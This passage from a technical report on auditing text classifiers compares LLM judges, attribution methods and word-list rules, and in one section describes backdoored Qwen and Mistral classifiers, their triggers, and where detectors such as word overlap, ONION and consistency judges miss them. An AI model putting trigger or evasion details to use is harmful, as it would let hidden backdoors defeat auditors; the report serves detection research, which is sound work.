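and kappa is (0.342 − 0.316)/(1 − 0.316) = 0.04. The judge flagged 77.1% of the faithful queries. Its recall was 86%, but its precision was only 20%, and flags placed at random would have been right 18% of the time.

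### Why a second sample gave a better result

The same judge reached a kappa of 0.42 on 200 further queries, which Liu and colleagues describe as a uniform random sample. The two figures differ mainly because the researchers chose most of the 234 pairs from those the judge had flagged, so its mistakes were far more common there than in everyday use.

This effect can be large. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 90 of 900 faithful queries, a rate of 10%. If an auditor samples all 90 but only 30 of the faithful queries that the judge passed, the rate in her sample is 75%. The real judge's 148 false flags are about 11% of the roughly 1,340 faithful queries in the whole collection, so its overall false-flag rate is above 11% but probably well below 77%. The selection also inflates the judge's recall, because unfaithful queries that it passed were less likely to enter the sample.

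The 200 queries may not be a uniform random sample either. Qwen3.6-27B, a stronger judge that the researchers tested later, had called 140 of them faithful, 20 slightly flawed and 40 unfaithful. It called only 10.4% of the pool unfaithful, so a random 200 should contain about 21 such queries. Because the counts are so round, the researchers probably filled quotas. If so, 0.42 isn't quite the figure to expect in everyday use.

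### Invalid grades that were valid

One mistake accounts for most of the false flags. The database has a column with the codes A, B, C, D, E and z, where E and z are valid codes for "other" and "not provided". When the result rows contained E, z or an empty value, the judge flagged the query for including invalid grades, apparently because it applied a familiar scale from A to D. The question did not require excluding those values.

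Liu and colleagues call this "grade hallucination" and attribute 98 of the 148 false flags to it. That count is uncertain because a second coder recognised only 68% of those cases, and agreement on whether a case belonged to the category had a kappa of 0.47. The second coder was gpt-4o-mini, the model under audit, although the researchers describe it as different from any judge they were auditing.

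Removing the result rows from the prompt corrected 93 of the 98 cases and raised kappa to 0.37, the best result among four revised prompts. But the judge then missed 60% of the unfaithful queries, up from 14%. The other three prompts also made it miss more of them.

Attribution scores might mislead a screener in the same way, as in the earlier example where a high interest rate counts in favour of repayment. Removing the attributions isn't an option, because the screener is supposed to judge them.

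### Better judges and more of them

Replacing the judge helped much more than rewriting its prompt. The table gives kappa for each model with the original prompt.

| Judge | 234 pairs, mostly flagged | 200 further queries |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false flags. Opus's published scores imply that it flagged 3 of the 192 faithful queries but caught only 27 of the 42 unfaithful ones. Qwen and Opus were too close to rank, so Liu and colleagues chose Qwen for routine work because it was cheaper, at about $0.10 per thousand questions compared with $30 for Opus.

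The researchers also ran the judges on 106 questions from BIRD, a public benchmark with expert-written reference queries. They examined the 65 questions that at least one judge had flagged and found 27 wrong reference queries, 23 of which an independent annotator confirmed. Qwen caught about 23 of the 27, and 8 of its 42 flags were clear false alarms. Its true recall may be lower, because nobody examined the 41 questions that every judge had passed. gpt-5.4-mini flagged 17.0% of sound queries on BIRD, compared with 4.7% on the company's data.

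Replacing gpt-4o-mini with gpt-5.4-mini as the judge worked better than combining the two. The models disagreed on 154 of the 234 pairs, and gpt-5.4-mini was right on 142 of those. Kappa was 0.63 for gpt-5.4-mini alone, 0.57 when a pair counted as flagged only if both models flagged it, and 0.07 when a flag from either model was enough.

A majority vote of gpt-5.4-mini, Qwen and Opus reached a kappa of 0.73, hardly better than Qwen alone. Accepting only unanimous verdicts raised kappa to 0.79 but left about 24 of the 234 pairs for a person to decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this gain comes from setting aside the hard cases.

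Extra votes add little when judges make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their combined vote carries about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 within juries of Qwen3 models, which makes five judges worth hardly more than one. For juries of MiniMax models the correlations were 0.664 to 0.706, so five would be worth about 1.3. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) combined different models to rate sentiment and toxicity. Adding a second judge reduced bias the most, and adding judges beyond the third made little difference.

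Voting also can't remove a bias that the judges share, as when four of the six audio models agreed on "Sneezing". *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that language models are good at accepting correct answers but poor at rejecting wrong ones, and that ordinary voting doesn't fix this. A screener this lenient would miss faults, the opposite of what gpt-4o-mini did with the database queries.

### Whether attributions help a judge

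In the University of Vienna master's thesis *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, Urban (2026) gave a language model attributions and measured whether its answers improved. Urban reasoned that if an explanation conveys how a model works, an observer who has seen it should get better at recognising that model's output.

The target model was DistilBART, which writes one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The judge was Selene-1-Mini, an 8-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to evaluate text. For each test article, the judge had to identify DistilBART's summary among five. The language models Llama-3-8B and Flan-T5-XL wrote two of the others, and humans wrote the remaining two, one for the same article and one for a different article.

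The prompt showed three example articles with DistilBART's summaries. In half of the comparison, Urban also listed, without scores, the sentences or phrases in those articles that had most influenced DistilBART, according to a variant of LIME. The table shows how often the judge picked each summary, averaged over three runs on 200 test articles. Random guessing would pick DistilBART's summary 20% of the time.

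| Attributions added to the examples | Picked DistilBART (correct) | Picked Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Top sentence | 5.8% | 83.3% |
| Top two sentences | 6.8% | 82.5% |
| Top phrase per selected sentence | 4.2% | 82.0% |
| Top two phrases per selected sentence | 4.5% | 82.8% |

None of the differences from the 6.2% baseline is statistically significant. The judge's accuracy was so far below chance because it consistently chose Llama-3's long, fluent summaries rather than guessing, as if asked which summary was best. In one case, it described the target's style as concise and free of embellishment, then chose the longest of the five summaries.

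Because the judge chose Llama-3's summaries so often, this comparison could hardly have shown a benefit from attributions. Urban ran a better test by removing those summaries, which left four choices and a 25% chance of guessing correctly. Accuracy was 32.2% without attributions, 34.6% with the top two sentences and 33.4% with the top two phrases. These gains are also within the variation between runs. Another version kept all five choices but included Llama-3's summaries in the examples as ones not to choose. This raised accuracy to 11.4%, but adding attributions lowered it again to 9.2% or 8.0%.

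Urban gives two reasons why the attributions failed. News articles put the main facts first, so every summariser relies on the same opening sentences. DistilBART also paraphrases, while Llama-3 tends to copy, so highlighted phrases can point the judge towards the wrong summary. In an article about a police raid, the highlighted phrase "The boys, aged 13, 15, and 16" appears almost word for word in Llama-3's summary, while DistilBART wrote "Three teenage boys". This explanation assumes that the judge saw the highlighted phrases for the test article, but according to the description of the experiment, it saw them only for the three examples.

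The thesis is weak evidence against using attributions in a classifier audit. A list of influential sentences is little help in identifying which model wrote a summary, but a high score for "Tuesday" is directly relevant to whether a film-review classifier has learned a shortcut. The judge was also a small model, compressed to fit on limited hardware. Its tendency to answer an easier question is a more general concern. A screener asked whether the scores fit the prediction might instead decide whether the prediction is right, and pass every correctly classified review, even when the classifier relied on a shortcut. An auditor could test for this by giving the screener correct predictions with shuffled scores.

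### When the judge sees an answer

A screener normally sees the classifier's prediction and the recorded label before it gives its own opinion, and either can influence that opinion. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using 441 business messages that people had labelled compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 then judged the same messages with and without an earlier label in the prompt.

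GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 errors when it was not shown the classifier's label, and 11.3% when it was. For the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label, it switched to the wrong label on 17, or 10.2%. The prompt with the label also gave an attempt number, so the label may not account for the whole effect. When the prompt only described the case as a revision, the correction rate was 23.0%, close to the original 21.6%.

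A warning to disregard earlier verdicts partly helped. With the warning, accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown. On the classifier's own errors, showing the label still reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step did not prevent the label's effect in either group.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a low earlier score that the researchers had picked at random. The earlier score lowered the average rating for seven of the eight models, by 0.03 to 0.71 points. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists recent studies in which source labels, appeals to authority and simulated peer pressure also shifted judges' verdicts.

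Tapwal, Kumar and Maple ran a more extreme test in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). They had five small models compare pairs of summaries labelled by the kind of system that had written each one. Most pairs were two paraphrases by the same language model, so the labels were the main difference between them. When the researchers swapped the labels and then revealed the correct ones, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. When the models had to write down their evidence before scoring, they changed only 5% to 22%. The paper reports no confidence intervals, and verdicts on nearly identical summaries are easy to overturn, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a label would sway a judge in a clear case.

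### Showing the input before the prediction

One remedy is to call the screener twice. In the first call, it receives only the review and labels it. The program saves that answer, then provides the prediction, the recorded label and the attribution in the second call. Putting the review first in a single prompt would not achieve the same thing, because the model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer.

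In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Zhou reports that a judge of school maths problems accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it saw them before working out its own, and 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. No study appears to have tested the effect of answering first on a screener that reads attributions. The closest example is the emotion-label audit that withheld the classifier's predictions from gpt-5.6-sol, but it did not also test the model with the predictions shown.

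The remedy can only be as good as the screener's own answers. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found that committing first made matters worse on a task the judge could not solve. The business messages suggest that this problem could be common. Even without seeing the classifier's label, GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistake on 65.8% of the 222 errors. Over all 441 messages, GPT-4.1 was right about 49% of the time, no better than the classifier. An auditor should therefore measure the screener's unaided accuracy on records with trusted labels before using its disagreements as flags.

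A saved label also leaves the attribution unexamined. In the first call, the screener could list the words that should decide the label, and a program could compare them with the highest-scoring words. This would stop the screener from inventing a justification for "Tuesday" after seeing its score, but it would also make the screener's expectations the standard, even where the data contradict them.

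When a language model judges a review in two calls, the second call should include the original review as well as the answer saved from the first. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 extract evidence in one call and decide from that evidence alone in the next. Over 24,000 judgements across all the methods compared, this reduced agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points relative to a structured prompt in a single call.

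## Clinical notes and backdoored classifiers: screening by fixed rules

A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same input, and an earlier label in a prompt can't influence it. Rules can check whether a narrative matches its SHAP scores, and two studies from 2026 also use them to look for faults in the classifier. The first compares SHAP scores with a list of suspicious words, and the second counts how many words an explanation shares with the input. Their successes and failures suggest what a language model would have to add.

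### "Likely home tomorrow"

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) audited a classifier that uses clinical notes to predict whether a patient will leave hospital the day after planned spine surgery. Their data covered 1,956 operations at one medical centre, and the patient went home the next day in 438 of them (22%).

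The notes often contain the answer the classifier is meant to predict. For example, a doctor may write "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" on the day of the operation. A classifier that relies on this sentence just repeats the doctor's plan, which the hospital already has.

Cho and colleagues filtered the notes by date, but the doctor wrote this one before the patient left, so the filter kept it. The filter may even have strengthened the shortcut. For patients who stayed longer, it removed all notes from the day before discharge onwards, which is when someone would write "home tomorrow". If those patients contributed notes from several days (the description is unclear), the phrase would have remained mainly in the notes of patients who went home the next day.

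The audit has five steps:

1. Train: fine-tune BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, on the notes as they are.
2. Score: calculate SHAP scores for the tokens in the training notes, and average the size of each token's scores, ignoring the sign.
3. Flag: select the tokens that have one of the highest averages and also appear on a list of discharge terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow".
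4. Mask: replace those tokens in the training notes with a special token that stands for a hidden word.
5. Retrain: train an otherwise identical classifier on the masked notes, and test it on notes with nothing masked.

In the researchers' example, the fourth step hides "tomorrow" but leaves "Likely home" and "if pain controlled". "Home" is also on the list, so presumably its average score was too low for it to be hidden. Notes also use the word in phrases such as "home medications", which would lower the average. Most readers could guess the hidden word, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may infer it too.

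### Performance before and after

| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The same team's *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) reports the same results, rounded, and describes a test set of 392 patients, 88 of whom went home the next day. The precision and recall figures fit that test set. The classifier would have correctly predicted 60 of the 88 discharges with 38 false alarms before masking, and 50 with 26 false alarms after. Total errors would have fallen only from 66 to 64.

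The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of discharge for patient $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the patient went home the next day and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Cho and colleagues take the drop of about a quarter as a sign of better calibration, which means that predicted probabilities are closer to how often patients actually go home.

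Hiding these particular words may not have caused the improvement. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not mask random words for comparison. They also mention that the mask token could itself become a signal. The test notes contain no masks, so a classifier that had learned to associate masks with discharge would predict fewer discharges in the test, even if it had learned nothing more about the patients.

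Brier scores can also improve without any masking. In the companion paper, rescaling a logistic regression's probabilities reduced its score from 0.19 to 0.14, although the researchers fitted the rescaling and measured its effect on the same patients.

The companion paper also tested masking on classifiers that combine notes with structured records such as laboratory results. After masking, three of the four classifiers stopped predicting discharge for anyone, yet their Brier scores improved from 0.09–0.10 to 0.02–0.03. Scores that low are impossible with the original mix of patients, 22% of whom were discharged. A classifier that gives every patient a discharge probability below 0.5 has a squared error of at least 0.25 for each patient who is discharged, so its Brier score would be at least 0.22 × 0.25 = 0.055. The published precision implies that only about 4% of patients in the masked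 test were discharged, so its Brier scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The main study's figures don't have this problem.

### What a fixed list misses

The rule can only flag words on the list, so it misses an unlisted word even if that word has the highest SHAP score. The audit therefore can't reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup messages.

A fixed list can also miss paraphrases. A doctor could write "Daughter will collect him in the morning", which reveals the plan without using any of the four published example terms. Other words have harmless uses, since "tomorrow" may refer to a blood test and "dc" can mean "discontinue". The companion paper partly handles this with another rule that masks "tomorrow" only near phrases such as "go home". Its authors acknowledge that their list is narrow and may miss subtler signs.

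SHAP adds fairly little to this procedure, since the researchers could have masked every term on the list without it, though they don't report that comparison. The scores would be more useful for finding words not on the list. BERT's vocabulary has roughly 29,000 tokens, so the companion paper's cut-off of the top 1% would leave at most 290, which a person could look through in a few minutes.

A language model would be more useful for the sentence about the daughter, because no single word in it reveals the plan. The model could read each note and mark any sentence that indicates when the patient is expected to leave. Neither paper tests this. Someone would still have to decide whether the doctor's plan is a shortcut, which depends on what the hospital wants the prediction for. Cho and colleagues accept that some of the masked language may be legitimate clinical planning.

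### A rationale instead of an attribution

Only the attacker knows a backdoored classifier's trigger, so an auditor can't list suspicious words in advance. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou instead look for signs of the trigger in the classifier's explanation. They trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, as classifiers that return a chosen label whenever a trigger appears. Accuracy on clean text was between 84.0% and 96.8%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoors. The triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time.

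The explanation here is a one-sentence summary of the text, which the classifier writes in the same reply as its label, rather than an attribution. This rationale may well be unfaithful, as self-explanations often are, but the method only requires triggers to change how the rationale relates to the input.

Liu and Zou call their measure Groundedness Drift:

$$D(x) = 1 - \max\{G_{\text{lex}}(x, r),\; G_{\text{tfidf}}(x, r)\}$$

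Here $x$ is the input and $r$ is the rationale. $G_{\text{lex}}$ is the share of the rationale's content words that also occur in the input, excluding common words and stock explanatory phrases. $G_{\text{tfidf}}$ compares the rationale with each clause of the input, gives rare words more weight, and keeps the highest similarity. A score of 0 means the rationale's words come from the input, and a score of 1 means none do.

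Take an invented review, "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat."

| Label and rationale | Content words found in the review | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Negative: "The plot drags and the jokes are flat." | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Positive: "A delightful comedy with great jokes." | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Positive: "An uplifting story with a wonderful cast." | 0 of 4 | 1 |

(The middle value assumes that $G_{\text{tfidf}}$ is no higher than ¼. With equal word weights it would be 0.22.)

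The measure can't detect contradictions. "The jokes never fall flat" says the opposite of the review but takes all its content words from it. A correct rationale in different words, such as "The reviewer was bored", would get a high drift score.

### Thresholds from clean examples

The auditor needs to know how much drift is normal. Liu and Zou run the classifier on 256 clean examples, group them by predicted label, and set a separate threshold for each group:

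$$\tau(y) = Q_{0.95}\{D(x_i) : f(x_i) = y\}$$

where $Q_{0.95}$ is the value that 95% of the group's scores do not exceed. The rule flags a new input if its drift is above the threshold for its predicted label. Separate thresholds make sense because rationales for some labels may naturally reuse fewer of the input's words. The groups follow the predicted label because the auditor doesn't know the true label of a new input.

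Each threshold depends on few examples. AG News has four labels, so an even split of the 256 examples gives 64 per label, about three of which score above the threshold. Labels with fewer than four examples use a threshold calculated from all 256.

The main results don't test these thresholds. To compare methods fairly, Liu and Zou set each method's cut-off afterwards, on the clean test examples, so that it would flag at most 5% of them. In a smaller test with Qwen, they set thresholds on the 256 examples and averaged the drift of five rationales per input. The rule flagged between 3.0% and 7.0% of clean text, which was close to the 5% target, but staying within it was not guaranteed.

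### Where word overlap worked

Liu and Zou tested both models on five datasets with four families of triggers, 40 combinations in all. Each result is an average over three training runs, with 200 clean and 300 triggered examples per run. The table gives the AUC averaged over the four families, and an AUC of 0.5 is chance. The judge in the last two columns is a language model that checks whether the classifier's reasoning is consistent with its label.

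| Dataset | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, Mistral | Judge, Qwen | Judge, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| TREC (types of question) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Word overlap let through at most 1.9% of triggered inputs in every combination except Qwen on AG News. It flagged at most 3.7% of clean text in every combination, including that one.

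The exception was Qwen on AG News, mainly with the SOS family of triggers, which look like ordinary sentences. For SOS, the AUC was 0.749, and 50.3% of the triggered articles got through. With Mistral, the same kind of trigger on the same dataset gave an AUC of 0.996, and only 1.0% got through. Liu and Zou conclude that the weakness comes from how Qwen writes its rationales rather than from the triggers. For instance, Qwen may have summarised the article correctly but attached the wrong label, which would keep the drift low. In the smaller test, averaging over five rationales gave an AUC of 0.898 and let 23.7% through, but that result came from a single training run.

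Not every rule did well. ONION, an older method, removes each word in turn and checks whether the text becomes more predictable to a language model. With Qwen, its AUC reached 0.986 for one family of odd-looking triggers but only 0.36 to 0.55 for SOS triggers, because ONION looks only at the input, and SOS triggers are ordinary sentences that don't stand out there.

### Why the consistency judge did worse

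The judge's AUC was below 0.5 in 13 of the 40 combinations. It missed at least 90% of triggered inputs in 35 of the 40, though that figure understates its performance. On toxic comments with Mistral, for example, the judge had an AUC of 0.924 for one family of triggers but flagged nothing. Many clean and triggered inputs probably shared the same top score, so any cut-off that flagged those inputs would have exceeded the 5% limit.

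Even by AUC, the judge did far worse than counting shared words, most likely because it compared the explanation with the prediction, while word overlap compares the explanation with the input. If a trigger makes the classifier answer "positive" and the classifier then writes "An uplifting story with a wonderful cast", the explanation agrees with the label but not with the review.

The method did much better in its original setting. Li, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, guided a model through its reasoning step by step and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. When GPT-4 was also the backdoored model, they detected 91% of triggered inputs on SST-2 and 85% on AG News, and wrongly flagged 6% and 9% of clean ones. The backdoor consisted of instructions in the prompt, so the model itself was unchanged and could often reason to the right answer, which contradicted the label the backdoor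 produced.

Li and colleagues did not test backdoors introduced by training, and they doubted that small models could reason well enough for the method to work. Liu and Zou's classifiers had backdoors introduced by training and were small, with only about 7 billion parameters. Liu and Zou also don't name their judge model, so it may have been much weaker than GPT-4.

Consistency checks can also wrongly flag clean inputs when a model often changes its answer. Li and colleagues treated a different answer after reasoning as a sign of attack, and with GPT-4 this flagged 57% of clean inputs on a set of algebra problems.

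### A language model that reads the input too

A fairer comparison would give a language model the input, the label and the rationale together. *When Backdoors Speak* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on explanations from a backdoored LLaMA 3-8B. GPT-4o was given each film review with its label and explanation, and classified them as coming from a clean or a backdoored model with 97.5% accuracy.

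That figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o's prompt included five labelled examples, and the backdoored ones contained the trigger. GPT-4o could have just looked for the same word. When the researchers kept the examples but tested it on a different trigger, accuracy was still 96.5%, which is better evidence that it was judging the explanations or the labels. On tweets with the original trigger, accuracy fell to 82%. Ge and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o with word overlap, so it's unclear which would have done better on their data.

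Their study shows a kind of explanation that a language model should handle better than a rule. In about 17% of triggered cases, the explanation named the trigger as the reason for the label. In one case, the reason given for a positive label was that the review contained the symbol "##". Such an explanation is probably faithful, but it makes no sense as a reason to like a film. A word-overlap rule would score the explanation higher for naming the trigger, because the trigger occurs in the input.

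Detection weakens sharply when an attacker has manipulated the rationale as well as the label.

### In the input, in support, or the cause

Liu and Zou distinguish between text that is in the input, text that supports the label, and text that caused the decision. They found strong evidence that checking for the first can detect backdoors, and partial evidence that checking for the second can. They regard checking for the third as an open problem.

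Whether a word is in the input, whether it supports the label, and whether it caused the prediction are separate questions for any audit. In the film review from the start, "Tuesday" is in the input and doesn't support the label "positive", but it may have caused the prediction. A program can check whether a word is in the input. A language model is most useful for judging whether the word supports the label, because that depends on meaning. Finding out whether the word caused the prediction requires testing the classifier itself.

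The note contains the phrase "likely home tomorrow", which supports a prediction of discharge, and the SHAP scores suggest that "tomorrow" helped cause that prediction. A screener could reasonably find nothing wrong with this record. To flag it, the screener would need to know that the hospital wants a prediction that doesn't depend on the doctor's plan.

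## What the cases share, and what screening thousands of examples requires

The table compares the main studies so far. The last column shows whether the researchers counted false flags, meaning sound cases that the screening marked as faulty.

| Study and material | What did the screening | Cases | How the researchers knew the truth | Errors found | False flags counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
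| Lungu and Trăușan-Matu: film reviews | Researchers reading SHAP or LIME scores and narratives | 8 real reviews (possibly 16), some invented | Their own reading | Doubtful labels, excess weight on "decent" | No |
| Luschi and colleagues: incident reports | Researchers reading LIME scores | 4 apparent errors | Their own reading | 2 wrong labels, weight on "handpiece" | No |
| Northcutt and colleagues: IMDB labels | Statistical rule, no attributions | 1,310 flags among 25,000 reviews | Votes of five paid workers | 725 doubtful labels | Yes: 585 of 1,310 flags |
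| Lapuschkin and colleagues: photographs | Program that clusters heatmaps, then people | Collection of 9,963 photographs | Adding or removing the feature | Source tags, border padding | No |
| Bolaños and colleagues: sounds | Six audio models and a text model | 30 clips per class, ten classifiers | Planted companion sounds | 3 of 4 learned shortcuts named | Only for the planted sounds |
| Adebayo and colleagues: X-rays, dogs | Similarity scores, 200 users | Three kinds of shortcut | Planted shortcuts | Tag visible, blur not | Partly: sound classifiers also looked suspicious |
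| Pratama and Tseng: loan narrative | Researchers applying three fixed tests | 1 narrative | SHAP and LIME scores | 3 wrong directions, top driver missing | No |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues: loans, jobs, education | Language model extracts claims, program compares them | 400 decisions per model | SHAP scores | 1.4% to 28.8% of directions wrong | Partly: 94 of 100 extractions entirely right |
| McMaster researchers: medical studies | None (GPT-4o produced the scores) | 200 studies | Classifier's answers to masked text | Poor scores from GPT-4o | No |
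| Liu and colleagues: database queries | Language model, no attributions | 234 queries, then 200 | Two researchers' labels | 36 of 42 unfaithful queries | Yes: 148 of 192 faithful queries |
| Cho and colleagues: clinical notes | Word list and SHAP scores | 1,956 operations | No separate check | "Tomorrow" and similar words | No |
| Liu and Zou: backdoored classifiers | Word overlap with written reasons | 500 texts per run | Planted triggers | At least 98% of triggered texts, except with Qwen on AG News | Yes: at most 3.7% of clean texts |

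None of these studies both had a screener read attributions one example at a time and counted its false flags. The three with a plain "yes" in the last column didn't use attributions. The film study is the closest to a full audit, but it has no counts, so nobody knows the precision or recall of such a screener.

Attributions have a better record of revealing shortcuts than wrong labels. Researchers can confirm a shortcut by removing the feature, whereas people found the wrong labels by rereading the text. In the film and incident-report studies, the same people found the errors and judged them to be errors. Planted faults avoid this problem, but they are often simpler than accidental ones.

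### An audit of 50,000 predictions

Suppose an auditor screens 50,000 predictions, of which 1,000 have a fault. Her screener catches 80% of the faults and wrongly flags either 10% or 1% of the sound predictions. These numbers are invented.

| | 10% false flags | 1% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Sound cases flagged | 4,900 | 490 |
| Total flags | 5,700 | 1,290 |
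| Share of flags that are real | 14% | 62% |
| Cases without a flag | 44,300 | 48,710 |
| Faults among them | 200 | 200 |

Sound cases outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so the share of flags that point to real faults depends mostly on how often the screener flags sound cases. If it flags 10% of them, catching every fault would raise that share only from 14% to 17%.

The same model can have very different false alarm rates on different data. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 1.6% of the faithful queries in Liu and colleagues' own database. On the public benchmark BIRD, it raised 8 clear false alarms among the 79 questions whose reference query the researchers had not found to be wrong, or about 10%. So an auditor can't assume that a rate measured on other data will apply to hers. Liu and colleagues recheck their judges against new human labels whenever the database structure or the model version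 changes.

A trial on 300 sound records is enough to distinguish between the two rates, since a 1% rate would produce about three false flags and a 10% rate about 30. Recall is harder to measure because 300 randomly chosen records would contain only about six faults. The auditor could add more faults by swapping labels or shuffling scores, but the measured recall would probably be too high, since artificial errors tend to be easier to find.

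The auditor may not have to review every flag separately. About two-thirds of gpt-4o-mini's false flags on database queries came from one misunderstanding about grades. If the 4,900 false flags followed the same pattern, a program could group them by the reason given, and the auditor could read 50 from the largest group and dismiss about 3,200 at once. That would leave roughly 2,500 flags, a third of them real. She would miss any real faults in the dismissed group. Grouping also helps with real faults, because 300 flags that all mention "Tuesday" probably come from one shortcut and need only one investigation.

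### Estimating what the screener missed

With 10% false flags, 200 faults remain among the 44,300 unflagged cases, but the auditor doesn't know that. Suppose she checks 200 of these cases at random and finds no fault. If a share $p$ of the unflagged cases is faulty, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{200}$. She can find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it by setting that chance to 5%:

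$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

A rate of 1.5% would mean about 660 missed faults. Since she has confirmed 800 faults among the flags, the screener's recall could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. Even if 200 faults remained, she would find none in 200 cases about 40% of the time.

A sample of 2,000 would contain about nine faults. If nine were found, the estimated number of missed faults would range from roughly 90 to 380, and estimated recall from 68% to 90%.

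The auditor could probably get a similar estimate from fewer checks by sampling more heavily where she expects faults, for example where the prediction and the label differ. She would then have to weight each group's fault rate by the group's size. Liu and colleagues made a similar correction after their Qwen judge labeled 84.3% of 1,482 queries faithful. They checked 200 by hand, reweighted the results, and estimated the true share at about 90.6%.

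Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter a great deal when faults are rare. Two of the researchers labelled those 200 queries separately and disagreed on seven. If a reviewer wrongly calls 1% of sound cases faulty, a sample of 2,000 will appear to contain about 20 faults in addition to the nine real ones, so a second person should check every apparent fault in the unflagged sample.

### The cost of attributions

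In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use 1,000 queries for each LIME explanation. At that rate, 50,000 explanations take 50 million queries. This is cheap for a small classifier that the auditor runs herself. If we assume one graphics processor handles 1,000 reviews a second, the job takes about 14 hours and costs about $21 at $1.50 an hour.

Explaining predictions costs far more if the classifier is a commercial language model. Liu, Yu and colleagues estimate that explaining 50 GPT-4o predictions costs at least $100, so 50,000 would cost at least $100,000.

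Explaining a smaller model in place of a large one saves money. A statistical test on up to 50 examples first checks whether the small model's explanations predict the large model's answers at least 90% as well as the large model's own explanations do. If they do, the small model replaces the large one on examples where both give the same answer. With the best replacement, explaining GPT-4o became about ten times cheaper for sentences from film reviews, but less than five times cheaper for exam questions.

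This saving is risky in an audit. A small model that hasn't been trained on the classifier's data is unlikely to have learned its shortcuts, but it will often agree with the classifier because both are right. A test on 50 examples could easily miss a shortcut that affects only a few predictions.

### The cost of the screener

This estimate assumes that the screener labels each review in one call and reads the whole record in a second call. For a 300-word review with a score for every word, 4,000 input and 400 output tokens across both calls seem reasonable. (Liu, Wu and Fang's database judge averaged 2,047 input and 284 output tokens in a single call.) The whole audit would then use 200 million input and 20 million output tokens.

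The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list, both from late 2026. Batch calls cost half as much but return results later, which suits an audit because it doesn't need immediate answers.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of audit | Cost with batch calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $30 | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $600 | $300 |
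| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3,000 | $1,500 |

At standard rates, GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Haiku, and GPT-6 Sol costs the same as Sonnet. Reasoning before the answer raises the cost. For Opus, 2,000 extra output tokens per record raise the batch cost from $600 to $1,600.

Costs in published studies can be out of date or miscalculated. Liu, Wu and Fang report $30 per thousand questions for Opus 4.7, but their own token counts and prices give $52. The same number of tokens would cost about $14 with Opus 5.5.

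An auditor can also run an open model herself. The Qwen judge took about 50 minutes to process 1,248 database queries on one processor. At that speed, 50,000 queries would take 33 hours. Liu, Wu and Fang assume a price of $0.30 an hour, which would bring the total to $10. The film-review records are about twice as long, so processing them might cost twice as much.

### The cost of people

Liu, Wu and Fang assume that a reviewer earns $10 to $20 an hour and checks about three questions a minute. That seems too fast for a long review with its scores, so the estimates below allow two minutes per case at $20 an hour.

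| Part of the audit | 10% false flags | 1% false flags |
|---|---|---|
| LIME scores for a small classifier | $20 | $20 |
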